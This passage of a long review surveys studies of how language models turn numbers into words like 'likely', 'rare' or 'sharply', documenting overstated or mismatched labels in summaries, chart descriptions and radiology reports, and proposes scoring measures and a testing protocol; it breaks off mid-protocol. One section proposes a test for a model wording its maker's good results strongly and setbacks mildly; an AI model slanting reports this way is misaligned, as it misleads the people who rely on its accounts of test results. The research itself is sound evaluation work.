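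All nine models tended to overstate likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only one point on average. Petridis and colleagues found an upward shift in how models read these words, which would lead one to expect understatement. The two experiments used different models and different standards, but they suggest that how a model reads these words may not reliably predict how it writes them.

GPT-5.4's likelihood score also fell, from 0.96 to 0.79, when the researchers gave it a different list of five labels. It may have left one label unused, which would have capped its score at 0.86, or it may have learned the IPCC's terms better.

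### Is the uncertainty result as bad as it looks?

No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. They all used only a few moderate labels, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", however much the estimates varied. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that even the largest models cannot reliably put this kind of uncertainty into words.

But all the simulated predictions were fairly precise. In the least precise prediction, 95% of the distribution lay between about 31% and 59%, and in the most precise, between about 4% and 7%. "Completely uncertain" could mean that every probability from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, and even the least precise prediction had only a quarter of that spread. A careful writer might not have called any of them "completely uncertain" or "highly uncertain".

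The calibration score penalises models for using few labels. A model that uses only two of the seven can't score above 0.36, even if it puts them in perfect order, and one that uses three can't score above 0.56. GPT-5.4's score of 0.37 may therefore reflect a small vocabulary more than a poor ranking. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty may disadvantage models that deliberately avoid extreme words.

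The score also depends on what counts as uncertainty. The main analysis ranked the predictions by $k$, roughly the number of past cases that a prediction is worth. For the same $k$, however, estimates near 50% vary more than estimates near 0% or 100%. When $k$ is 50, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points for a prediction of 45% and about 3.5 for one of 5%. A model that judged uncertainty by how much the 100 numbers varied would rank the predictions differently from the researchers.

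Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also scored the answers by variance instead. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, Qwen3 32B's from 0.33 to 0.54, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 0.23 to 0.46. GPT-5.4's new score is about as high as a model can get with three labels.

This improvement doesn't prove that the models were responding to the spread of the estimates. At least one prompt explained that uncertainty meant "uncertainty in the predicted risk", but the instructions also asked how uncertain "the event" was. A model that answered the second question would call an event uncertain if its predicted risk was near 50%, even if the prediction was precise. Its score would also rise under the new method, because predictions near 50% have the largest variance.

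The models' labels still weren't very good. "Somewhat certain" is reasonable for a range of 31% to 59% but too weak for one of 4% to 7%. Removing the two "somewhat" labels didn't help, and no model scored above 0.24 with the remaining five.

To check whether arithmetic was the problem, the researchers gave the models the most likely value and $k$ directly. No model improved on either task, and several small ones did slightly worse. For likelihood, this is good evidence that the difficulty lies in choosing the word, since a model given the probability has nothing left to calculate. The evidence is weaker for uncertainty, because the models were given one prediction at a time. A model given "350" had no information that $k$ ranged from 50 to 950 across the experiment, so it had nothing to compare the number with.

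### Findings that lose their limits

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: leaving out which people or how many of them it applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning the finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain kind, but ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

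Across all the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. The table shows the number of broad conclusions in the 100 medical abstracts and in summaries of them.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
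| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds that a summary would draw a broad conclusion. The problem worsened for every model given this prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only one wording, though, so other requests for accuracy may not have this effect.

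In a comparison based on 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. Summaries by press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have been no better than the models'.

These results concern the scope of claims, not the size of effects. Suppose a model condenses the coding assistant's results to "The new model deletes fewer files." Peters and Chin-Yee would count this as too broad because it applies a result from 600 test runs to the model in general. They wouldn't object to "The new model had vastly fewer failures in this test", although "vastly" exaggerates a drop from 10 to 5. They also judged summaries against the original text without asking whether the text's own conclusions were justified.

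Their newest models date from early 2025. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer systems on a related problem with a different method. They studied long research reports that AI systems wrote from many sources and looked for conclusions stronger or broader than those sources supported.

For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the report's sources for supporting evidence, and another searched them for limits and counterevidence. A model then scored the conclusion from 1, for no overstatement, to 5. The researchers consider a conclusion that scores 3 or more materially overstated. On 65 research questions, 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored that high, compared with 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

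These percentages are rough. When a human annotator scored a sample of the conclusions, only 62% of those the model had scored 3 or more also got 3 or more from the annotator. But some examples are clear. One report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data, when the sources showed only that it can reduce the problem. That wording exaggerates both the size and the scope of the effect.

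The Claude models stayed closest to their sources in the 2025 study, but here the newer Claude models overstated about twice as often as the two GPT systems. The tasks were very different, so this doesn't show that Claude models got worse, but it does mean that a good result on short summaries is a poor basis for choosing a model to write long reports.

### Trend words in chart descriptions

Studies of chart descriptions deal more directly with words for size and change. In *ChartInsighter*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 70B the data behind 20 line charts and asked each model to summarize every chart. The summaries contained 199 errors in 1,083 sentences.

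About 44 of the errors gave the wrong direction for a trend, such as describing a fall as a rise. About 44 others omitted important details. In about 18 cases, a model used a word such as "significant" for a fluctuation that was minor compared with others in the chart. Those cases make up fewer than 2% of all sentences, but many sentences probably contained no such word, so the error rate among those that did would be higher.

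Judging whether a word misdescribes the size of a change can also be difficult. To show how someone might use their summarising software, Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who objects to the word "sharp" for the decline in Britain's coal emissions after 1955, because emissions in the United States fell more sharply. But Britain's emissions were much smaller to begin with, so a drop that looks modest in tonnes could still be a large share of them. Whether "sharp" is accurate could therefore depend on whether the comparison is with American emissions or with Britain's own earlier ones.

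*ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark of 896 complex charts from scientific papers. Seven models were given only the image of each chart and had to describe it in at least 150 words. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged what share of the statements in each description were correct. The average was 95% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 73% for Llama 4 Scout.

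Many of the mistakes were wrong numbers rather than wrong labels. Models misread the height of a bar or confused two colours, and then described a trend that wasn't there. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) confirms that models still misread values. Three models described 102 charts, and the researchers could check numbers against the underlying data for 76 of them. The researchers checked only statements that the models had marked as coming directly from the material they were given, and 22.5% of the numbers in those statements didn't match the data.

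Adding data tables or other text to the chart image raised the share of matching numbers by 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 for Llama 4 Scout, but made no clear difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model that misreads a chart can choose the right trend word only by luck, so some apparent errors with these words may disappear when the model has the data.

*ChartFI* doesn't score words about size separately, and its researchers found that automatic checks can easily miss them. Two of the four checking methods they tried first broke each description into simple facts, which could reduce "significantly increase" to "increases". The check then confirmed the direction but missed the exaggeration. The method they chose compares the whole description with the chart, and it caught 88% of the errors in a trial. Even so, a 95% score for correct statements doesn't mean that 95% of the size words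 were right.

### Swapped words in radiology reports

A model may also be given a good label and fail to keep it in its summary. Paschali, Aali and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) by changing words in the conclusions of 300 reports on medical scans, such as replacing "mild" with "severe", or "no evidence" of a disease with "cannot exclude" it. Six models then wrote summaries for patients, and a seventh, GPT-5, compared summaries of the original and altered reports to check whether they reflected each change.

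GPT-5-mini, the best of the six overall, missed these shares of the changes:

| Type of word | Changes missed by GPT-5-mini | Changes missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Body part | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty, such as "cannot exclude" | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Description, such as "mild" or "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease or abnormality | 8.1% | 11.7% |

GPT-5-mini missed 23.7% of the changes for "substantial" and 24 of the 46 for "suspicious", which can mean that something may be cancer. A patient could therefore learn the correct name of a condition but not how serious it is or how sure the radiologist was.

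The true error rates may be lower. A change counted as missed if GPT-5 failed to list it, so some of the recorded failures may have been GPT-5's errors. Two radiologists agreed only moderately with each other, and GPT-5 agreed with each of them about as well. Some of the altered reports also contained up to 16 substitutions, including implausible ones, and a model that ignored an absurd word might have handled a real report correctly.

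The models sometimes added their own expressions of confidence. Paschali and colleagues classified 100 unsupported additions to GPT-5-mini's summaries. Twelve were expressions of confidence that the radiologist hadn't used, and 45 were recommendations for follow-up.

This experiment shows what happens to a label when a model rewrites a sentence, but it doesn't test how a model turns a number into a label. The researchers changed some measurements, for example from 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm, but when scoring they accepted a phrase such as "mild enlargement" in place of a size, as long as the summary kept the severity and other details of the finding. They didn't separately check whether "mild" was the right word for a given number of millimetres.

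### What might cause the errors

Models seem too cautious in some of these experiments and too bold in others. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models used moderate labels where stronger ones would sometimes have fitted, while Peters and Chin-Yee found that models made confident statements where the original texts were more limited. Neither a general tendency to exaggerate nor one to hedge can explain both findings.

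One proposed cause is the text that models learn from. People often overstate research findings and use probability words inconsistently, so a model trained on their writing could pick up the same habits. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee says "LLMs may inherit the tendency to make broader claims" from such texts. This idea is plausible but untested, and it doesn't explain why the models made broader claims than the abstracts they were given, or why Claude models did so much less than Llama 3.3 70B, which presumably learned from similar text.

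*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a more specific mechanism. It examines how lay people, scientists and two leading models interpret *generics*, statements such as "the treatment helps patients" that don't specify how many. The models may interpret such a statement more broadly than its author intended and then write a summary to match, in which case the broad claim would come from a misreading. The researchers present this as a possible consequence of their results and didn't show that it causes bad summaries.

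The models' choices in the uncertainty task fit a preference for middling words. But that only describes the pattern, and the same choices could have come from confusion about the question or from reasonable caution about fairly precise predictions. GPT-5.4 used all seven labels for likelihood and had no such preference there, so any preference for middling words must depend on the kind of quantity, at least in that model.

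Training that rewards pleasing answers may also contribute to these departures. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to produce the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely useful to ones that are carefully qualified. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which this kind of training made models express unwarranted confidence or hedge less, so there is some evidence for the general effect.

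There is much less evidence that training on human ratings causes broad summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, made fewer broad claims than most of the other new models. But OpenAI had also used human ratings to train that version, and the models differed in many other ways. A proper test would compare the same model before and after this training. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that the accuracy prompt may have failed because mentioning inaccuracies makes them more likely, just as people told not to think of something tend to think of it more. This explanation is also untested.

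The best evidence is for lost context, where the model never had the details that should have limited its claim. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2%. For the rest, the models relied on search results, which for Luna were extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An extract of that length may include a study's main finding but will often omit its limitations.

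The researchers then had both models write the reports again, giving them the full text of the documents that the original report cited, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more for overstatement.

| What the model received | GPT Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
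| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Missing context was therefore part of the problem, but supplying it helped little unless the model was also told to use it. The instructions alone noticeably helped Sonnet but barely helped Luna. Reports written with both the context and the instructions were longer than the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions, so the models hadn't lowered their scores by saying less. One original report recommended only flexible protection for what an AI system has already learned, and the new version also listed the stricter methods its sources supported.

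The full documents contained limits and counterexamples that the models had never seen. The exact statistics that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave their models only restated what those models could already work out from the 100 estimates, which may explain why the statistics did not improve their results. For the coding assistant, repeating that there were 5 failures would probably not help a model choose between "rare" and "common". The number of runs, the old model's result and the harm done by each deletion would give it something to compare the 5 with.

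## How to measure the mismatch between label and number

How well "rare" describes 5 failures in 600 runs depends on the standard. The failure rate may fall outside the range an official scale assigns to the word even though most readers picture a rate close to the true one, or the reverse. A single combined score would hide such disagreements, so a test needs several measures.

| Question | Measure | Status |
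|---|---|---|
| How far is the number from the label's official band? | Distance outside the band | Proposal, close to published measures |
| How badly does the word fit the number in ordinary use? | Poor fit | Proposal, using published curves |
| What number do readers take from the prose? | Reader recovery | Published in several forms |
| Do stronger labels go with larger numbers? | Ordering score | Published |
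| Does the label change when only the stakes change? | Paired test | Published in a looser form |
| Does it change when the news is good or bad for the system's maker? | Paired test | Proposal |

The proposals have no track record, so anyone who uses them should first try them on a few cases where the right answer is obvious.

### Pairing each label with its number

Before scoring a label, an annotator has to find the number it describes. For example, the summary "File deletions are now rare and have fallen sharply since the last version" contains two labels, "rare" and "fallen sharply", and each needs its own record.

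| Label | Number | Unit | Comparison class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rare" | 5 in 600 (0.83%) | Share of test runs with a deletion | Not stated |
| "fallen sharply" | From 10 in 600 to 5 in 600 | Change in that share | Not stated, perhaps earlier updates |

A missing comparison class is worth counting in its own right, because nobody can say whether "sharply" is accurate without one.

Software that checks summaries for wrong numbers already does part of this work. *CHI* (2026) pairs each number with the noun phrase it belongs to, so that a $4.2 billion purchase price isn't mistaken for $4.2 billion in annual revenue. It allows differences of up to 5% for rounding and accepts numbers that follow from the source by simple arithmetic, such as a half-year total from two quarters. The 5% tolerance is sensible for checking numbers but risky for labels, because a smaller difference can change which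 label is correct. Under the EU's terms for side effects, 0.98% is "uncommon" and 1.02% is "common", although they differ by only about 4%. The record should therefore contain the unrounded number.

*LOOMSUM* (2026), on summaries of long documents that mix text and tables, uses a language model to check the value, metric, entity, unit, direction and reporting period of each numerical claim. The model separately checks whether the source supports the link between a number and its explanation. For example, a summary might say that failures halved because of a new safeguard. Failures may have halved, and the safeguard may exist, even if the safeguard didn't cause the drop.

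A fuller record would include the population, conditions, time and uncertainty of the measurement, as *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) proposes for medical findings. For the coding assistant, that means recording that the 5 failures came from 600 test tasks and that the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 1.9%.

The annotator should copy the label word for word. When Wang and colleagues reduced chart descriptions to simple facts, "significantly increase" could lose the word "significantly". The method that extracted these facts and tested them with code caught 73% of errors, compared with 88% for the method that used the original wording. Lost words explain only part of that gap, because the code also contained faulty logic.

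Some labels look like probabilities but describe amounts. Teigen gives the example of batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in a test. People pick 2.5 hours as a "likely" duration, even if far fewer than half of the batteries last exactly that long. They also say that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5. An annotator who compared "likely" with the probability of exactly 2.5 hours would record a large error for a sentence most people would find accurate. Annotators therefore need to record whether the word describes a probability or a typical value.

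Two people should fill in the records independently. Researchers can then publish how often both marked the same words as labels, and how often they matched a label to the same number. Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other, so many researchers also give *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they decide whether each of 100 labels is supported by a number, and agree on 90. If each annotator answers "yes" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68 by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

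For comparison, Singha Roy and colleagues had two people score 73 claims for overstatement on a five-point scale, without knowing which system had written them. The two gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point on 96%. Their kappa was 0.62 for whether a claim scored 3 or more. Matching a label to a number is probably easier than judging overstatement, so a much lower kappa for matching would suggest unclear instructions.

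### Distance outside the band

If a scale gives a label the band from $L$ to $U$, and the true number is $x$, the distance outside the band is

$$d=\begin{cases}L-x & \text{if } x<L\\ 0 & \text{if } L\le x\le U\\ U-x & \text{if } x>U\end{cases}$$

A positive result means the label overstates the number, a negative result means it understates it, and zero means the label is correct on that scale. For rare events, ratios are more informative than differences, so $L-x$ becomes $\log_{10}(L/x)$ and $U-x$ becomes $\log_{10}(U/x)$. A result of 1 then means the number is off by a factor of ten, and 0.3 means it is off by a factor of two.

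| Number and label | Scale | Band | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, "very likely" | IPCC | 90–100% | +20 points | Overstated |
| 15%, "very unlikely" | ICD 203 | 5–20% | 0 | No miss |
| 15%, "very unlikely" | IPCC | 0–10% | −5 points | Understated |
| 0.4%, "rare" | EU | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | −0.6 powers of ten | Understated |
| 0.83%, "uncommon" | EU | 0.1% to just under 1% | 0 | No miss |

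The sign always refers to the recorded quantity. On the IPCC scale, "very unlikely" understates a 15% chance of failure and so overstates how safe the assistant is. If one annotator records the chance of failure and another records the chance of success, they will give the same mismatch opposite signs.

In the 0.4% case, the number is four times the upper limit of the EU's band for "rare", but only 0.3 percentage points above it, which looks trivial next to an error of 20 points. Over 100,000 runs, "rare" means fewer than 100 failures, and a 0.4% rate would produce about 400. Below about 1%, powers of ten are therefore a better measure of the mismatch than percentage points. Close to 100%, the annotator should apply them to the failure rate, because a system that works 99% of the time fails ten times as often as one that works 99.9% of the time.

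A label that fits the measured rate may not fit the true one. "Uncommon" fits 0.83%, but if the assistant's true failure rate is 1.9%, the top of the confidence interval, the label understates it by about 0.3 powers of ten. It helps to calculate the distance at both ends of the interval as well as for the measured rate. If a test produces no failures, the measured rate is zero and its logarithm is undefined, but the upper limit of $3/n$ (0.5% for 600 runs) can replace the measured rate. A summary that calls failures "very rare" after such a test could understate the true rate by as much as 1.7 powers of ten.

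The published alternatives measure slightly different things. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured how far each number was from the middle of its label's range. The middle of the IPCC's band for "likely" is 83%, so a writer who correctly calls 70% "likely" would be counted as 13 points off. Wintle and colleagues measured the overlap between a reader's range and the official band, which can only be done if a reader has given a range. Measuring how far a number falls outside the band takes only the label, the number and the scale, so a program can do it for thousands of sentences. But it doesn't work for most labels, including "substantial" and "sharply", because they have no official band.

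### How poorly a word fits

A scale treats all the numbers in a band as equally good. Membership functions are more gradual, and they describe how people use words rather than how an organisation defines them. If $\mu(x)$ is how well a word fits the number $x$, from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{poor fit}=1-\mu(x)$$

If a summary calls an 85% forecast "likely", the fit is 0.4 for the earlier reader whose curve ends at 95% and 0 for the one whose curve ends at 80%. Subtracting each fit from 1 gives a poor fit of 0.6 for the first reader and 1 for the second, an average of 0.8.

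Researchers can draw the curves from a quick survey. Wintle and colleagues showed 809 people seven phrases without any context and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability each phrase could mean. They turned each person's three answers into a triangle that rises from 0 at the lowest value to 1 at the best and falls back to 0 at the highest, then averaged the triangles. This method scores the fit too low near the ends of the range. Someone who answers that "likely" could mean as little as 60% presumably accepts the word at 60%, but the triangle gives it a fit of 0 there.

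Poor fit doesn't show whether a label is too strong or too weak. It also can't exceed 1. For the reader whose curve for "likely" ends at 80%, the word has a poor fit of 1 at both 85% and 99%, although using it for 99% is the worse mistake.

Sometimes no label on the writer's list fits well. For the reader whose curve for "likely" rises from 0 at 50% to 1 at 70%, the word has a poor fit of 0.4 at 62%. If every other word on the list fits worse, "likely" is the best available choice and the mismatch comes from the list. A fairer score for the writer is the poor fit of the chosen label minus that of the best available one.

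### What readers recover

Reader recovery is the most direct measure. People see only the prose, estimate the number behind it, and the researcher subtracts the true number $x$ from the median of their estimates:

$$R=\operatorname{median}(r_1,\dots,r_n)-x$$

A positive result means that readers overestimate. The experiments on intelligence reports, climate reports and medicine leaflets all used some version of this measure, though they often reported averages or the share of estimates within a range.

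The median is safer than the average when the true number is small. Suppose five managers read that deletions are "rare" and expect them in 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of runs. The average is 5.3%, largely because of the 20% estimate, while the median is 1%. If the true rate is 0.83%, reader recovery (the median estimate minus the true rate) is only +0.17 points.

That result would be misleadingly good on its own, because two of the five managers expect a failure rate of at least 5%. If the company blocks any model that fails in more than 2% of runs, those two would block a model that meets the standard. It therefore helps to report the median together with the share of readers whose estimates fall on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

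Readers can misjudge a risk even when they see the number. In the trial with statin patients, those who read the percentage also overestimated the risk, though by much less than those who read the word. Only the difference between the two groups shows how much the word added to the error, so every test of reader recovery should include a group that sees the number.

Distance outside the band and reader recovery can have opposite signs for the same sentence. By the EU's definition, "rare" understates a 0.4% rate. If readers took the word to mean 18%, as the statin patients did on average, they would overestimate the rate by more than 17 percentage points. A writer who switched to "uncommon" to fit the EU's scale might make readers' estimates even worse.

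### Scoring the order of labels

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured calibration with an adapted version of the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether values rise across groups with a known order. Each label is a group, and its values are the numbers the model described with that label.

The score compares every pair of numbers that received different labels. A pair counts 1 if the stronger label goes with the larger number, 0.5 if the numbers are equal, and 0 if the order is wrong. The total, divided by the number of pairs, is

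$$S=\frac{C+0.5\,T}{P}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order, $T$ is the number of pairs with equal numbers, and $P$ is the number of all the pairs compared. Perfect order gives 1, random labels give about 0.5, and perfectly reversed order gives 0.

Suppose a model labels five forecasts as follows:

| Label | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | 10%, 40% |
| Likely | 30%, 70% |
| Very likely | 90% |

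There are four pairs between "unlikely" and "likely", two between "unlikely" and "very likely", and two between "likely" and "very likely". Seven of these eight pairs are in the right order. The exception is the pair in which 40% is labelled "unlikely" and 30% is labelled "likely". The score is 7/8, or 0.875.

Pairs that share a label don't count, so a model could call 10%, 20% and 80% "unlikely" and 90% "likely" and still get a perfect score. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore multiplied the score by a penalty for unused labels. With $k$ labels used out of $k_{\max}$, the penalty is

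$$\frac{\log k}{\log k_{\max}}$$

For the five forecasts above, the model used three of the IPCC's seven labels. The penalty is 0.56 and the final score is 0.49, about what a model would get by picking from all seven labels at random. The researchers also tried a milder penalty, the square root of $k/k_{\max}$, which would give a final score of 0.57. No model could use all seven labels in five forecasts, so it is clearer to publish the score without a penalty and state next to it how many labels the model used.

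The bigger weakness is that labels can be in the right order and still be inaccurate. A model that calls 30% "likely" and 60% "virtually certain" gets a perfect score, even though those labels overstate the probabilities by 36 and 39 points on the IPCC scale. The round-trip error has a similar weakness, since a model that misuses a word consistently can still convert it back to the right number.

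Correct labels can also lower the ordering score. Because the IPCC's bands overlap, an author may call one finding "likely" at 95% and another "very likely" at 92%. Both labels are allowed, but the pair is in the wrong order and scores 0. The score is therefore most useful for labels that have no official band, such as "slight", "moderate" and "substantial", and for quickly finding models whose choice of stronger or weaker words has little relation to the numbers.

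### Same number, different stakes

Some errors show up only when two sentences are compared. Suppose a model describes an 8% chance of deleting a scratch file as "very unlikely" but an 8% chance of deleting a customer database as "unlikely". Both labels are correct on the IPCC scale, so the distance outside the band is zero each time, even though the stakes affected the choice of label.

A paired test gives the model the same number twice and changes one other fact. If $\ell$ is a label's position on an ordered list, the bias over $N$ pairs of prompts is

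$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i^{\,\text{high stakes}}-\ell_i^{\,\text{low stakes}}\right)$$

In the example, "very unlikely" is second from the bottom of the IPCC's list and "unlikely" is third, so the bias for that pair is +1. The steps on the list aren't equally large, so a researcher who has readers' median estimates for each label can use those instead of positions and get the bias in percentage points.

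There is good reason to expect such an effect. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists an event's severity and frequency among the factors that influence how people use and understand probability words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found no consistent effect of high or low stakes across their six settings, but those settings also differ in other ways. Catastrophic floods are rarer than good restaurants, for example, so the effects of severity and frequency could have cancelled out. Changing only what the deleted file contained would isolate the effect of stakes much better.

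A bias in this test isn't necessarily a fault, because readers tend to take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. A model that used a slightly weaker label for the database might therefore leave readers with a more accurate figure than one that used the same label for both. Since the paired test shows only that the stakes affected the label, reader recovery is needed to tell whether the change helped.

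### Good news and bad news for the maker

A company may use its own model to summarise tests of its products. Training or instructions could lead that model to describe good results strongly and bad ones mildly, even when every number it reports is correct. The obvious test is to ask it to summarise a fall in failures from 10 to 5 out of 600, then a rise from 5 to 10, and see whether it calls the fall "substantial" and the rise "slight".

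That isn't quite a fair comparison, because the fall is a halving and the rise is a doubling. The model could have a legitimate reason to use different words. It might also describe everyone's good news more strongly than their bad news. Both problems largely disappear if the researcher repeats the test with a rival's product and subtracts:

$$F=(g_{\text{own}}-b_{\text{own}})-(g_{\text{rival}}-b_{\text{rival}})$$

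Here $g$ is the strength of the word for the good news and $b$ is the strength of the word for the bad news. Suppose "slight" counts as 1, "moderate" as 2 and "substantial" as 3. The model calls its maker's improvement "substantial" and its maker's setback "slight", but calls both of the rival's results "moderate". Then $F$ is (3 − 1) − (2 − 2), or 2. A positive value means the model's wording favors its maker over the rival. The products should have invented names, so that the model can't draw on what it has learned about real ones.

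*Faithful by Design* (2026) reports the closest published result. Annotators rated clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their scores for selective reporting suggested that the models tended to present results favourably. However, the models could be presenting every result this way, which $F$ would not count as favouritism.

Models also give varying answers to the same prompt, so each prompt needs several repetitions. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured consistency as the share of matching pairs among repeated answers. If a model answers "unlikely" eight times and "very unlikely" twice, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, so its consistency is 0.64. A bias no larger than the difference between two batches of identical prompts is probably noise.

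### Judging a text by the forecasts readers make from it

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a text by what happens after someone has read it. They call a language model *linguistically calibrated* for a particular reader if that reader's forecasts are right as often as they should be. Of all the answers to which the reader gives a 40% chance, 40% should turn out to be correct:

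$$\Pr(\text{answer is correct}\mid\text{reader's forecast is }p)=p$$

To test this, the researchers took quiz questions with known answers and turned each into a request for a paragraph on the topic. A model wrote the paragraph, including statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance" or "I am certain". A reader told to ignore outside knowledge then picked the most probable answer and gave its probability.

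The researchers sorted the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and compared each group's average confidence with the share of correct answers. Their main measure, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_j\frac{n_j}{N}\left|\text{accuracy}_j-\text{confidence}_j\right|$$

If 100 forecasts have an average confidence of 80% and 70 of them are correct, that group has a gap of 10 points.

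The researchers also used the idea to train a small model, Llama 2 7B. The model first learned from summaries that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often the claim appeared in eight drafts. It then wrote paragraphs and received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the final model's texts than from those of a model trained only to be accurate, and the answers were at least as accurate.

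The definition is useful here because it makes calibration depend on the reader. The same sentence can be well calibrated for a pharmacist who knows the EU's definition of "rare" and badly calibrated for a patient who doesn't. But the test scores the system's number and the wording together. Suppose a forecasting system reports 80% for events that happen 70% of the time, and a writer picks a word that readers take to mean 70%. The readers' forecasts are perfectly calibrated, although the label differs from the system's number by 10 points. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher has to compare readers' estimates with the system's number rather than with outcomes.

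Useless text can also have a low calibration error. Band and colleagues point out that a model that gave its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim would have no calibration error, but readers couldn't tell its correct claims from its incorrect ones. They therefore also plotted accuracy against confidence to see whether the forecasts covered a wide range. A summary that described every failure rate as "typical" would have the same flaw, so a test of labels should check that readers give clearly different estimates for clearly different numbers.

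### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

A language model can estimate the numbers implied by ten thousand sentences overnight, while human readers are slower and more expensive. Band and colleagues used Claude 2.0 for most of their evaluation and compared its answers with those of paid human readers.

| Texts | Correlation between people | Correlation between people and Claude |
|---|---|---|
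| Model after both training steps | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Model after the first step only | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Model trained only for accuracy | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The near-perfect agreement for the model trained only for accuracy means little, because its texts rarely expressed doubt and readers nearly always answered 100%. When texts did express doubt, people agreed with each other more than they agreed with Claude.

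Even 0.63 may overstate the model's agreement with readers. The researchers began with 117 people and kept the 15 who did best on two rounds of tests. They later removed five because their agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. The remaining readers also had instructions to interpret the text literally, and most of the relevant statements contained numbers, which are easier to agree on than words. Ordinary readers would probably agree with the model less on a phrase like "fairly likely". On the other hand, the correlations between people come from only 5% of the sample, and Claude 2.0 is several generations old.

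Newer models have other limits as readers. Petridis and colleagues found that models give most probability words higher numbers than people do, so an understated label would look accurate when a model reads it. A model's repeated answers also vary less than the answers of different people, so a model may match the median reader and still not reflect a manager who takes "rare" to mean 20%. If the same model writes and reads the summary, the test would not detect a word that the model uses differently from people.

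One remedy is to give the model a list of the probabilities people associate with common phrases. For a test on biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude human values for ten phrases, such as 75% for "likely", 30% for "possible" and 15% for "unlikely", and had it infer values for other phrases. Duan and colleagues compiled a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings each. When a text contains several of these expressions, they average the values, because there is evidence that listeners do the same. A program can look up words in such a table without using a model.

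However, a list gives everyone the same fixed reading, while people's readings change with the context and the stakes. Lists also differ from one another. Respondents in Kucharski's quiz gave "unlikely" a median of 20%, not 15%. Model readers and tables are good for finding suspicious sentences in a large collection, but the size of the mismatch should be measured using people's readings.

### A protocol for testing a summariser

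A company that wants to know whether its model describes test results faithfully could proceed as follows.

1. Collect the sample before looking at the labels. Real summaries show how common mismatches are, while invented results make it possible to change one fact at a time. With about 400 labels, a mismatch rate of 10% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Labels from the same summary tend to share the same faults, so they should come from many summaries. The sample should include rates below 1% and numbers close to the edges of bands, where labels are most likely to go wrong.

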